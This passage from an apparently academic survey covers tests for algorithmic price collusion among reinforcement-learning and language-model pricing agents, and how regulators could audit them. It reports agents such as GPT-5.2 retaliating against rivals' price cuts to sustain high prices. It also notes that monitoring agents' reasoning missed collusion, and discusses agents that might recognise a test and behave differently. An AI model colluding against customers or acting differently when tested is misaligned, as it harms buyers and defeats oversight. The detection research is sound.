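| Forced change in the rival's price | Responder's change |
|---|---|
| Up by two steps (0.157) | +0.099 |
| Up by three steps (0.236) | +0.066 |
| Down by two steps (0.157) | −0.057 |
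| Down by three steps (0.236) | −0.074 |

Banerjee concludes that the agents punish price cuts and accommodate price rises. However, the agents can only choose prices relative to their rival's. An agent that always chose to match would follow its rival's price up and down without having learned to punish. Running the same test on untrained agents would show how much of the pattern comes from the action set.

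The responses to price cuts are also small. Under the demand formula, a seller maximizing only its current profit would lower its price by about 0.07 after the two-step cut and 0.10 after the three-step cut. Banerjee's agents reacted less than that, so these figures alone are not enough to tell punishment from ordinary competition.

Banerjee also tested whether undercutting is profitable by starting the sellers at high prices, forcing one to cut its price, and then letting both choose their own prices again. The cut was unprofitable. Banerjee then retrained the agents in a market with an order book, where some buyers commit for a while to any seller that undercuts deeply enough, and stay with it even if its rival retaliates. In this market the cut became profitable, and the gap between the average price and the Nash price shrank by 47 percent.

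The fall in prices could mean that fear of retaliation had kept them high. But it could also mean that the agents had failed to notice that cutting prices pays, because the order book makes cutting more rewarding, which would help them notice.

### Markets that close

Airlines have to sell their seats before the plane leaves. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, modelled this with two sellers that each have 8,800 seats and set prices for 20 periods. As in the optimal-execution market, reasoning backwards from the last period should lead both sellers to compete from the start.

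On an index that is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome, the trained PPO agents averaged 0.43 and the DQN agents 0.23. The DQN agents raised their prices gradually early in the episode and undercut each other near the end. They had apparently learned that a late price cut goes unpunished, but had not extended that reasoning to earlier periods.

Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to deviate in period 1 or period 9. The other agent reacted slightly, and the deviator soon returned to near its earlier price. Over the episode, the deviator broke even, while the other agent lost 0.2 percent of its profit. The researchers conclude that the agents maintain high prices through rewards and punishments. The researchers also mapped the price each agent would choose in different situations, and found that each agent prices lower after its rival has cut its price.

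A deviation that breaks even only just meets the deterrence condition. A held run, in which the responder repeats its baseline prices, would show whether the reaction cancelled a real gain or there was little to gain. Limited stock makes this harder to guess, because a seller that sells more seats now may run out later. Forcing a deviation in each period in turn would also help, since periods 1 and 9 both leave plenty of time for punishment.

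The PPO agents colluded more but did not seem to punish strongly, much like Frick's. However, the PPO agents in the optimal-execution study reacted enough to make the forced sale unprofitable, so the algorithm alone does not determine how strongly agents respond to a deviation.

### Punishment without a deviation

In these experiments, each agent sees its rival's price. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, considered firms that see only the market price, which depends on total output and random demand. When the price is low, a firm may have produced too much, or demand may have been weak. In Green and Porter's strategy, firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars, which the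 firms have to carry out because cheating would otherwise go unpunished.

An experimenter who forces such a firm to deviate could see a price war that would have happened anyway. Suppose the sellers in the two-price market cannot see each other's prices, only a public signal that is good or bad. The signal is bad 10 percent of the time when both price high and 60 percent of the time when one cuts its price. After a bad signal, both price low for five periods.

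The experimenter forces a one-period price cut and uses the same random draws in the forced run and its baseline. The signal is bad in both runs in 10 percent of these pairs and good in both in 40 percent. In these cases the cut's only effect is to earn the deviator an extra 0.0304. In the remaining 50 percent the cut causes a price war, which costs the deviator about 0.34 on average at a discount factor of 0.95. Overall the deviator loses about 0.14, so the strategy deters the cut even though it is profitable in half the pairs. The share of profitable cuts can be used as a test when nothing is random, but it would be misleading here.

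With separate random draws, price wars would start at different times in the two runs. These sellers spend a third of their time in price wars even when nobody deviates, so in any later period there would be about a 44 percent chance that only one run was in a price war. Such differences average out in a large sample, but in a small one they can hide the response. With shared draws, the two runs soon coincide again after the punishment. If an agent draws its price from a normal distribution, the experimenter can share the draws by multiplying the same random number by the agent's current standard deviation in each run and adding the result to its mean price.

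The number of repetitions needed depends on how much the deviator's gain or loss varies across pairs of runs. If its standard deviation is s, the average over n pairs has a standard error of s/√n. In the example, s is at least 0.17, so a standard error of 0.01 takes at least about 300 pairs.

As in the optimal-execution study, repeating the test on the same trained pair does not show how often training leads to punishment. Frick's final figure of 36 percent comes from 200 forced cuts, and its 95 percent interval of 30 to 43 percent treats the cuts as independent, although each trained pair supplied two of them. If both agents in a pair always gave the same result, the interval would be about 27 to 46 percent.

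### Rivals hidden behind a price

In Sivachandran and Paleja's quantity-setting market, cheating is hard to detect when firms cannot see each other's output. The price equals a demand level, randomly 290 or 310, minus the firms' total output. If a firm produces 20 extra units when demand is high, the price is the same as if nobody had cheated and demand had been low. Agents that saw only this price colluded less than agents that saw each other's output, but they still colluded. Sivachandran and Paleja did not force the price-only agents to deviate, so it is unclear whether those agents had learned anything like Green and Porter's strategy.

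With simulated agents, the experimenter can control what the responder observes to test whether it reacts to the deviation itself or to the resulting low price. In one run, the deviator produces more, but the responder sees the baseline price. In another, nobody deviates, but the responder sees the low price that a deviation would have caused. An agent using a trigger strategy reacts only in the second run because it responds to the price.

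Traders face a similar problem because an asset's price reflects everyone's orders. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which informed traders using reinforcement learning earned collusive profits by reacting too weakly to their information. Dou and colleagues found two explanations. Traders may hold back because an aggressive trade would bring punishment, but this explanation applies only when price efficiency and information asymmetry are not too high. They may also hold back because they share a learning bias, sometimes called "artificial stupidity", and this happens even in efficient markets.

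A forced deviation can help distinguish a price-trigger strategy from a shared bias. If the experimenter freezes the policies and makes one trader trade aggressively, a price-trigger strategy should produce a reaction that removes the deviator's gain. Traders that merely share a bias have no such strategy, so the deviator should keep its gain. Either explanation can hold, depending on the market, so a result from a quiet market may not carry over to a noisy one.

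### Electricity bids

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, forced deviations on agents that cannot see their rivals' bids. Four generators offer power on a network with seven locations. The operator picks the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand without overloading the lines, and prices can differ between locations. Each generator then sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every location. Because demand is constant, a generator can tell from a change in prices that somebody changed its bid, but not who.

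The researchers trained agents in 18 versions of this market and chose three for the forced deviation. They chose stable outcomes in which at least one generator could gain by deviating, so the three cases provide little evidence of how common punishment is. In each case, they replaced one generator's bid with its most profitable bid against the others' latest bids, and kept updating it for a number of periods.

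With low demand and large cost differences, the other three generators temporarily lowered their bids, and the deviator's profit fell. With low demand and moderate cost differences, two of them lowered their bids while the third hardly reacted. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the third generator left the punishing to the other two. With medium demand and large cost differences, the others showed no comparable reaction and the deviator kept its gain. The researchers attribute the high prices in that case to the network, because congested lines can shield a generator from competition.

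The forced deviator was generator 1 in the first case and generator 5 in the last, so the contrast is useful but may partly depend on which generator deviated. The other generators also continued under the learning regime during the deviation. If they were still updating their policies, some of their reaction may be new learning, which a repeat with frozen policies would exclude.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then retrained the agents with very little memory and a very low discount factor. The punishments disappeared in both low-demand cases, but the bids did not fall consistently. The researchers conclude that the network accounts for part of the high prices even where agents punish.

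Their remaining check starts from the learned bids and lets the generators take turns switching to their most profitable bid. They treat it as a sign of collusion if the first deviators gain but profits later fall below the original level, as happened in the two low-demand cases. But two sellers in the two-price market that always price high would also pass. The first to cut its price would earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, then the other would cut too, and both would earn 0.2229. The check identifies outcomes that are more profitable than competition, but it does not show that anyone punishes deviations.

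### Training agents not to retaliate

If punishment keeps prices high, agents trained not to punish should charge less. Sivachandran and Paleja trained agents this way with a method called CURB. It compares the distribution of an agent's prices after its rival's lower prices with the distribution after its rival's higher ones, over the last 500 periods. The larger the total variation distance between these distributions, the more CURB subtracts from the agent's reward. An agent that ignores its rival is not penalized. Every 100 periods, CURB also gives each agent five invented experiences in which the agent cuts its price and nobody retaliates.

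The researchers trained each version 20 times and forced one seller to cut its price to check the effect of the penalty. Without the penalty, the other seller also cut its price, and both prices recovered within a few periods. With a strong penalty and no invented experiences, the other seller did not respond.

In the 2020 market, the full method lowered the profit gain from 88 percent to less than 1 percent. At the strength the researchers used to compare the two parts, the penalty alone achieved only part of this reduction, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. Discouraging retaliation was therefore not enough to restore competition. Sivachandran and Paleja had anticipated this, because two sellers that both charge the monopoly price unconditionally incur no penalty. The invented experiences help by teaching such sellers that cutting the price is profitable. Because the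 full method can also lower prices that punishment does not sustain, its success does not prove that punishment kept prices high.

Sivachandran and Paleja also offer a proof that a strong enough penalty eliminates punishment, but it seems to have a gap. The penalty in the proof depends on the agent's whole rule, so it is the same for every action in every situation. Subtracting the same amount from all of a Q-learner's estimates does not change which action looks best, so an agent that already punishes would have no reason to stop. In the experiments, the penalty varies with recent play, which may be why it works there.

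### Reading reciprocity from probabilities

Researchers who study cooperation often want agents to learn punishment, although it is unwelcome in a market. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rule with a one-period memory consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. One can measure reciprocity by holding the agent's own last action fixed and calculating how much its partner's last action changes the agent's probability of cooperating.

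A tit-for-tat agent cooperates with probability 1 if its partner cooperated in the previous round and 0 if its partner defected, whatever the agent itself did. A win-stay-lose-shift agent responds the same way if it cooperated in that round, but the opposite way if it defected. For win-stay-lose-shift, averaging the effect of the partner's action over these two cases gives zero, which would hide the punishment completely. Reporting the probability of cooperation after each of the four combinations of actions is therefore safer.

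Whether a given probability of punishment deters defection depends on the payoffs. Suppose a responder in the two-price market ignores a price cut with probability f and otherwise prices low for one period. If the deviator cuts once and then returns to the high price, its expected loss from punishment is 0.95 × (1 − f) × 0.2195. This exceeds the gain of 0.0304 unless f is above about 0.85, so the responder could ignore five out of six cuts on average and still deter them.

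Foerster and colleagues (2018) read policies this way in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Their LOLA agents account for how their own actions affect what their partner learns. Two ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned cooperation probabilities close to those of tit-for-tat.

Larger games have too many situations to list. In *Maintaining Cooperation in Complex Social Dilemmas Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) instead paired their agent with partners that always cooperated or always defected. They had built the agent to reciprocate by switching between a cooperative policy and a selfish one. It uses simulations to estimate how much its partner has gained by defecting. Once this gain is large enough, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel it, then cooperates again.

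Pairing an agent with partners that always cooperate or always defect shows whether constant defection earns a lower payoff than constant cooperation. It doesn't show whether the agent would forgive a partner that stopped defecting, so grim trigger and tit-for-tat would look the same. Forcing a cooperative partner to defect for one round, then letting it choose its own actions again, would distinguish the two strategies.

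### Learning win-stay-lose-shift by self-play

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that Q-learners trained by self-play, with both players using the same Q-table, can move from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift, also called Pavlov. The proof requires initial Q-values that are optimistic within certain limits.

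In Banchio and Mantegazza's game at g = 1.8, each player earns 3.6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. At a discount factor of 0.6, defecting together forever is worth 2/0.4 = 5 to each player. Suppose both agents start by defecting, and each estimates the value of cooperating after mutual defection at 6. As they keep defecting, their estimates of the value of defecting fall towards 5. Once those estimates drop below 6, the agents try cooperating.

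After both agents cooperate, they still prefer to defect, so they alternate between the two. Alternating is worth (2 + 0.6 × 3.6)/(1 − 0.6²) = 6.5, starting from a round in which they defect. If their estimate for continuing to cooperate is 7, their estimate for defecting eventually falls below it and they cooperate every time. Cooperating forever is worth 3.6/0.4 = 9, so their estimate for cooperating rises and they have no reason to switch back.

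Without exploration, the two players always make the same choice, because they share a table and start from the same situation, so there is never a round in which only one defects. The part of win-stay-lose-shift that punishes a lone defector is therefore left over from the starting rule, which always defects. The proof for agents that explore a little also relies on one-sided defections being too rare to change this part of the table.

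A forced defection would still trigger punishment and then a return to cooperation. The threat is also credible, because two players using win-stay-lose-shift are in equilibrium under these payoffs. But the agents did not learn to punish by playing against defectors, and a deviation test on the finished policy cannot show this.

Bertrand and colleagues found a different path when they replaced the table with a neural network. They trained the network against a random player and then against itself, recording the probability of cooperation after each outcome. The network went from always defecting to cooperating even after its partner alone had defected. Punishment emerged later in training, around iteration 6,000, when the network began to defect in that situation again, completing win-stay-lose-shift.

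Self-play is a strong assumption, since competing firms would not normally share a table of learned values. Bertrand and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time, but kept switching between strategies and used win-stay-lose-shift most often. Such learners could punish a forced defection at one point in training but not a little later. Repeating the test on copies saved at many points in training would show how often the agents punish defection.

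## Language-model agents

Some pricing agents are large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and write replies to prompts. Each period, the agent reads its instructions, past prices and perhaps its own earlier notes, then writes a price. It has no table of learned prices to inspect, and it may never have trained in a market. The experimenter can still force a price cut and can also change the text the agent reads.

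### GPT-4 in the 2020 market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4-based agents set prices for 300 periods in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later studies still use this design.

Each agent's prompt gave its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. The prompt left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was also a program. Because the model keeps no memory between periods, the agent rewrote two files in each reply, one for plans and one for insights, which went into its next prompt. When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with the files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them every period.

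Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added a warning against actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more units sold. Agents with the first prompt also said this statement was true in 20 out of 20 trials, so it gave the agents no new information.

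In 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the one-shot Nash level. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second and brought profits close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69, and profits were about 55 percent of the way from the Nash to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43 percent of the way from the Nash to the monopoly level.

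### Estimating responses from ordinary play

Fish and colleagues used prices from periods 101 to 300, without forcing any price cuts, to estimate how each GPT-4 seller's price depended on both sellers' prices one period earlier. With the first prompt, the coefficient on the rival's price was 0.10, so a rival's price cut of 0.10 went with a cut of about 0.01 in the next period. The coefficient on the seller's own last price was 0.48, so about half of a change in its price carried over to the next period. With the second prompt, the coefficients were 0.02 and 0.28. The researchers conclude that this behaviour is consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme, and that the scheme is steeper under the first prompt, which leads to higher prices.

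The coefficients are too small to support much of that conclusion. GPT-4's 10 percent is less than the 29 to 44 percent that Tran and Yu calculate for a seller that only maximises its current profit. However, some of GPT-4's runs settled above the monopoly price, where the competitive response is weaker. Tran and Yu also ran the regression on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, after telling it that future profit did not count, which left it no reason to punish anyone. Its coefficient was 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

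### Planting a fear of price wars

In a separate experiment, Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war keeps prices high. They split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all about avoiding one. They then chose three of these sentences, including one that advised against drastic price drops because of the risk of a price war.

For each of the 42 runs, the researchers went back to each of periods 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with one of the three sentences, erased its insights, and asked for a new price. The 3,024 new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the originals, about one step on the 2020 price grid. The effect was larger with the second prompt (0.058) than with the first (0.020). The researchers suggest that agents with the first prompt already behaved as if they feared price wars, usually without mentioning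 that fear in writing.

Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself. When the researchers planted sentences about undercutting in the same way, prices fell by 0.038. The erasure was the same for both kinds of sentence, so the gap of 0.077 between them must come from their content.

It is less clear that fear of a price war raised prices. All three price-war sentences also advise the agent not to cut its price much or often, and an agent that follows instructions would set higher prices after reading that advice even without any mention of a price war. Planting the advice alone would separate the two explanations. The experiment also concerns only what an agent expects from its rival. To find out whether the rival would retaliate, the experimenter has to cut a price.

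### What the experimenter can change

| Intervention | What it holds fixed | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite one agent's price | Both agents' instructions and everything they read before the cut | The deviator's notes may explain a price it never charged |
| Edit the price record the responder reads | The market and the deviator | The new price may not fit the responder's sales, profits and notes |
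| Edit the responder's notes | Its instructions and the price record | Anything else useful in the notes disappears |
| Change the responder's goal | The price record and notes | The notes still contain plans made for the old goal |

Overwriting the agent's price is the method closest to the standard test. Tran and Yu let the deviator write its note as usual and replace only its price. In the next period, the deviator reads a price that its note does not explain, which might make its later prices erratic. Fixing the deviator's price at its baseline after the cut avoids this problem.

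Editing the price record can show whether the responder reacts to the price it sees or to its own profit. A real price cut lowers both, but the experimenter can show the responder the low price with normal profits, or the normal price with low profits, and compare the replies. Each comparison needs only one reply, so it is easy to repeat hundreds of times. However, a capable model may detect that the figures are inconsistent.

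Replacing an agent is a more drastic change. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents based on GPT-6-Luna set prices in five markets for 30 periods. Three of the markets reached collusive prices. The researchers then continued each market for ten periods in three versions, keeping both sellers, replacing one with a fresh agent, or replacing both. The fresh agents opened near the highest allowed price, above the monopoly price. Replacement ended the collusion by raising prices, so a fresh agent is a poor substitute for a competitive one.

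Erasing memory can also have less effect than it seems to. In the same paper's auction pilot, sellers whose memories were wiped read the public record of trades and kept asking the same price as before.

### Randomness, memory and wording

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different prices. A single difference then enters both agents' price records and changes every later prompt. Tran and Yu give the forced run and the baseline the same random seeds, and check the pairing by running the test with nothing forced. On their own servers, the two copies of the responder made the same decision in 94 to 98 percent of calls. Through OpenAI's online service, where seeds only approximately reproduce outputs, they agreed in 23 to 45 percent. The average difference was close to zero in both cases, so poor matching mainly increases the number of repetitions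 needed.

These agents can keep adapting after training is switched off, because they also learn from what they read. A Q-learner with a one-period memory keeps no record of a price cut once prices have recovered. The agents in Fish and colleagues' study could still read about the cut for 100 periods, and longer if they wrote it in their notes. Play therefore rarely returns to exactly the same situation, and the experimenter can't trace the agents' rules from every starting point, as was possible in the 2020 market. Forcing a second cut after prices recover would show whether the responder punishes it more harshly than the first.

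An off-the-shelf language model has no training partner, so experimenters have no trained pair to freeze or rematch. A record of earlier play can partly substitute for a training partner. Luo and colleagues gave language-model agents such a record before the game, and agents with more collusive records tended to restore high prices even after a rival had exploited them. Experimenters can swap these records between agents, much as others have swapped trained partners.

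An experimenter can tell a language-model agent to care less about the future instead of retraining it with a lower discount factor. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Prices were about 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents, about 10 percent above it with one patient and one short-sighted agent, and roughly competitive with two short-sighted agents. A milder instruction barely changed GPT-4's prices. When Fish and colleagues told it that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. Its plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

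Even the unit of currency can affect how close an agent's prices are to the monopoly price. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten leaves every equilibrium at the same position between the Nash and monopoly prices. Tran and Yu did this with six open-weight models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and the position of the agents' prices changed in six of the seven cases. Mistral-7B, for example, went from 75 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price to only 9 percent. An agent whose prices shift like this is probably following a rule of thumb about the numbers it sees, whatever its prices look like.

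Models may also copy numbers from their prompts. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, an untrained small model opened at exactly that price in 51 percent of sessions, although it almost never charged that price otherwise. A responder that matches a forced price cut might therefore be copying the latest number in its prompt. Showing it an equally low but irrelevant number, with no price cut, would help distinguish copying from retaliation.

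### Forced price cuts on newer models

An experimenter can force a price cut without looking inside the language model, using only a copy of the market and the text each agent reads. The opacity of language models therefore doesn't rule out this test, though Keppo and colleagues argue that it makes measuring outcomes the only feasible way to diagnose collusion.

Tran and Yu applied the test to thirteen models that had no training in the markets. For some of the pricing agents they used the first prompt and the notes files of Fish and colleagues, forced one seller to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, and measured how far the other followed in the next. In this table, 1 means that the responder matched the whole cut:

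| Responder | Share of the cut it followed | Share a seller maximising current profit would follow |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, told that only current profit counts | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Only GPT-5.2 responded clearly more strongly than ordinary competition would explain, and only when future outcomes mattered to its objective. The estimate comes from 24 forced cuts in eight sessions. Even when the three cuts in each session are treated as one observation, the 95 percent interval stays above 0.77.

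However, only two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Tran and Yu rebuilt those two sessions from their saved prices and notes and forced six more price cuts in each. The responder matched every cut, and the deviator lost an average of 0.28 of one period's Nash profit in one session and 0.41 in the other.

They then took one of the two sessions, kept the prices and notes, and changed only the sentence about the goal, so that future profit no longer counted. The responder lowered its price by just 40 percent of the cut on average, about what a seller maximising current profit would do. This is the most convincing evidence that GPT-5.2's matching is a response to incentives, since a model that copied prices out of habit should have kept doing so. But it comes from four forced cuts in one session, which was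 chosen because its prices were high.

Forced-deviation tests found no evidence of punishment among traders that had no instruction to punish. Of 140 tests, two showed a significant response, and chance would produce about three. In most of these tests, traders saw only the total of all orders. Under that condition, the test failed to detect punishment even by traders that Tran and Yu had told to punish, so it could easily have missed it in others. In the 24 tests where traders saw each other's orders, none responded significantly, although traders told to punish clearly did.

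Tran and Yu trained small models against a rival that frequently undercut the models' prices. The models learned only to match its cuts. A costly price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten periods and earned about 5 percent more than matching, but the models did not learn to wage one in any of nine training runs. They almost never tried it, so they had no chance to learn that it was more profitable.

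When the researchers forced a price war into one in ten of the model's answers during training, the model learned to wage one in all four runs. In three of the four, however, copies of the model later did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. The test's starting price can therefore determine whether a trained model appears to punish.

There is less evidence on repeated dilemmas. Tran and Yu mention a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which language models cooperated in repeated games but rarely resumed cooperating after the other player defected. A scoring rule that requires prices to return to their earlier level would miss this punishment, just as it would miss grim trigger.

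### Written reasoning as evidence

In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its replies, and it also retaliated. The open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of replies, but none retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, about four in five messages proposed acting together, yet the traders ignored every forced deviation.

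Even a specific written plan may not determine the price an agent sets. Nine of GPT-5.2's sixteen final plans contained a rule for matching a rival's lower price. In the rebuilt session where future profit no longer counted, the agent read the same plans but mostly did not match the lower price. Agents can also punish without a written plan. The small trained models keep no notes, but copies of some of them match a price cut in full.

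Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested more directly whether reading an agent's reasoning would reveal collusion. For each of nine models, they listed which variables the reasoning described as affecting which others, such as the rival's price affecting the agent's own. They then estimated from the market data which variables helped to predict which, and scored how closely the two sets of relationships agreed, from 0 to 1. With two sellers, GPT-5 scored 0.94 and had a profit gain of 56 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 and had a profit gain of 98 percent. Across the nine models, the score and the profit gain were not significantly related.

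Lee and Park conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. That seems right, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning is inaccurate. In one run with three sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning referred to every rival, while the price data showed only one of the six possible influences between sellers. An agent's reasoning can correctly describe its threat to respond to a price cut, but the price data won't show that response if no rival ever makes the cut.

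Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the closest match between the intentions it wrote down and its pricing, so its cooperation was quite visible in its reasoning. Asking a model about its intentions in advance is less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

An agent's written reasoning is most useful as a prediction to test. If its plan contains a rule for matching price cuts, the experimenter can force a cut and see whether the agent follows the rule. The experimenter can then delete the rule and force the same cut again. If the response disappears, the written rule was probably part of its cause. If the response remains, the agent can work it out without the rule, from its instructions and the price record.

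### Agents that recognise a test

Lee and Park warn that probing an agent with hypothetical moves by its competitors may fail if the agent detects the probe and adapts. A language model could notice that the market looks artificial, or that a rival has cut its price for no apparent reason after months of stability. Fish and colleagues point out that models may have learned from published research on collusion, including their own paper. A model that has read about the 2020 market might recognise a unit cost of 1 and prices between 1.47 and 1.93.

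If the agent suspects a simulation from the start, its suspicion affects both the baseline run and the forced run. The impulse response then measures how the agent behaves in a simulation, but it might behave differently when pricing real products. If the forced price cut arouses the suspicion, only the forced run changes. An agent that would normally punish the cut might then leave its price alone, and the experimenter would mistake genuine collusion for spurious collusion. Running the test without a forced cut wouldn't reveal this problem, because nothing would arouse the agent's suspicion.

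The experimenter can make the agent less likely to recognize the test by forcing price cuts of a size that occurs in ordinary play and by changing the currency and the product. Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested can also help, though an agent may notice a test without mentioning it.

Tran and Yu's results for agents instructed to punish show that the test can detect punishment when agents have no reason to hide it. A more informative check would be to instruct an agent to punish price cuts unless it suspects a test. If the same model reliably punishes without that exception but stops when the exception is added, it can probably recognise the test.

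## Auditing deployed agents

In the simulated markets, researchers had access to both agents, knew the demand formula and could rerun the simulation as often as they wanted. A competition authority investigating two real sellers may have only a history of their prices. Its access determines which of the checks it can run and therefore what it can conclude.

### Four levels of access

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) distinguishes between authorities that hold the code, training data and price histories, those that can only query the trained policies, and those that have only prices. Permission to change a live price is a further kind of access, which a firm could grant without revealing anything about its software.

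| Access | Checks it allows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full policies and training code | All of them, including retraining without memory and comparison with untrained agents | The deployed agents may have changed since |
| Copies that answer queries | Forced cuts and rises, scripted opponents, rematching, and the best plan if there are few enough situations | No retraining or untrained comparison |
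| Permission to change live prices | A limited number of forced cuts or rises | No baseline run, and the agents may learn from the test |
| Market records only | Responses to shocks that happened anyway | No control over what changed or when |

An auditor with copies of the agents also needs an estimate of demand, because a pricing agent outputs prices, not sales. Without one, the auditor can see whether the responder cuts its price but not whether the deviator loses money. Even with a copy of only one firm's agent, the auditor can feed it any sequence of rival prices and, given a demand estimate, calculate the most a rival could gain against it.

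### Querying a copy

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a screen that needs no demand estimate. The auditor records the prices both policies would set after every possible pair of prices, then draws an arrow from each pair to the next. The most important features of the resulting graph are how many pairs lead directly to the settled prices and how many return paths run through a single pair, which would make that pair a bottleneck.

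In the two-price market, two win-stay-lose-shift sellers always pass through the pair of low prices when they return to the high price, which makes that pair a bottleneck. Two always-defect sellers have no bottleneck because they go straight to the low price from every situation.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the screen on 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Profit gain had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the bottleneck and −0.67 with the number of direct arrows. These correlations are useful for a method that uses no prices or profits, but they don't show that punishment causes the high profits.

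The screen also cannot distinguish two sellers that always price high from two that always price low, because their graphs are identical once the auditor removes the price labels. Grim trigger is hard to detect too, because its high-price outcome is cut off from the rest of the graph. In a three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the screen classifies as competitive are of this kind. Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore describe the screen as a guide to where an authority should look, not as a finding of collusion.

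The number of queries needed to build the full graph grows quickly with memory length and the number of sellers. In the 2020 market, a two-period memory raises the number of situations from 225 to 50,625, and adding a third seller raises it to about 11.4 million. A forced-deviation test needs only the few situations that follow the deviation, so it remains feasible when building the full graph is not.

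With either method, the authority has to verify that the copy is the policy the firm uses. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that testing copies can be reliable. Real pricing software takes far more inputs than an auditor can try, and the inputs it receives in use may differ from the simulated ones. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that firms can hide conduct from tests. These are strong reasons not to clear an agent just because it passes, but they matter less when a copy retaliates against a price cut under realistic conditions, since the auditor has then seen the behaviour directly.

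### Changing prices in a live market

A live test needs the cooperation of only one firm. That firm cuts its price, and its rival reacts as it normally would.

The test costs the deviating firm money. In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a forced one-period price cut cost it 0.173 on average, about half of one period's profit. The rival loses money too, although it may have done nothing wrong. Under the 2020 demand formula, a cut from 1.78 to 1.62 lowers the rival's profit by 27 percent in that period. Customers benefit from a forced cut but pay more during a forced rise. If the rival follows grim trigger, a single cut could permanently end the high prices, which would help customers but prevent the authority from repeating the test.

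The authority can't observe the same market both with and without a forced price cut. If the sellers compete on many products, it can randomly choose some for the cut and compare the rival's next price changes on those products with its changes on the others. Suppose the rival's daily price changes have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 100 products in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so an average response of 2 percentage points would be easy to detect. The comparison measures only the average response across products, and it fails if the rival's agent reacts to a cut on one product by changing its prices on others.

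Repeatedly forcing price cuts can change the agents under study. At a learning rate of 0.15, five forced cuts with the same result move a Q-learner's estimate for that price 56 percent of the way towards the result, and twenty move it 96 percent. The deviator might learn that undercutting is profitable and continue after the test, or learn from the rival's response never to undercut. It is therefore better to force a few widely spaced cuts and save a copy of each agent before and after every one. Running the same deviation on both copies shows whether the test changed the policy.

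Testing only the version a firm first installed has a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues treat an agent's strategy as its initial policy and the rule it uses to adapt during play. A frozen copy shows only the policy, so to test an agent that keeps learning, the authority also needs the adaptation rule or a series of copies.

### Learning from shocks that happened anyway

Economists studied cartels long before anyone could copy a seller's decision rule. They looked for events that disturbed prices and asked whether competition alone could explain what followed.

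Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly records of the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel, from 1880 to 1886. Prices fell sharply at times, but falling demand or costs could have caused this even if the railways' behavior had not changed. He therefore estimated demand and pricing together, allowing the pricing rule to switch between a collusive and a competitive form, and rejected the hypothesis that no switch had occurred. Because it is uncertain which weeks were price wars, Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, allowed for misclassified weeks and still found that the railways had reverted to competition at times.

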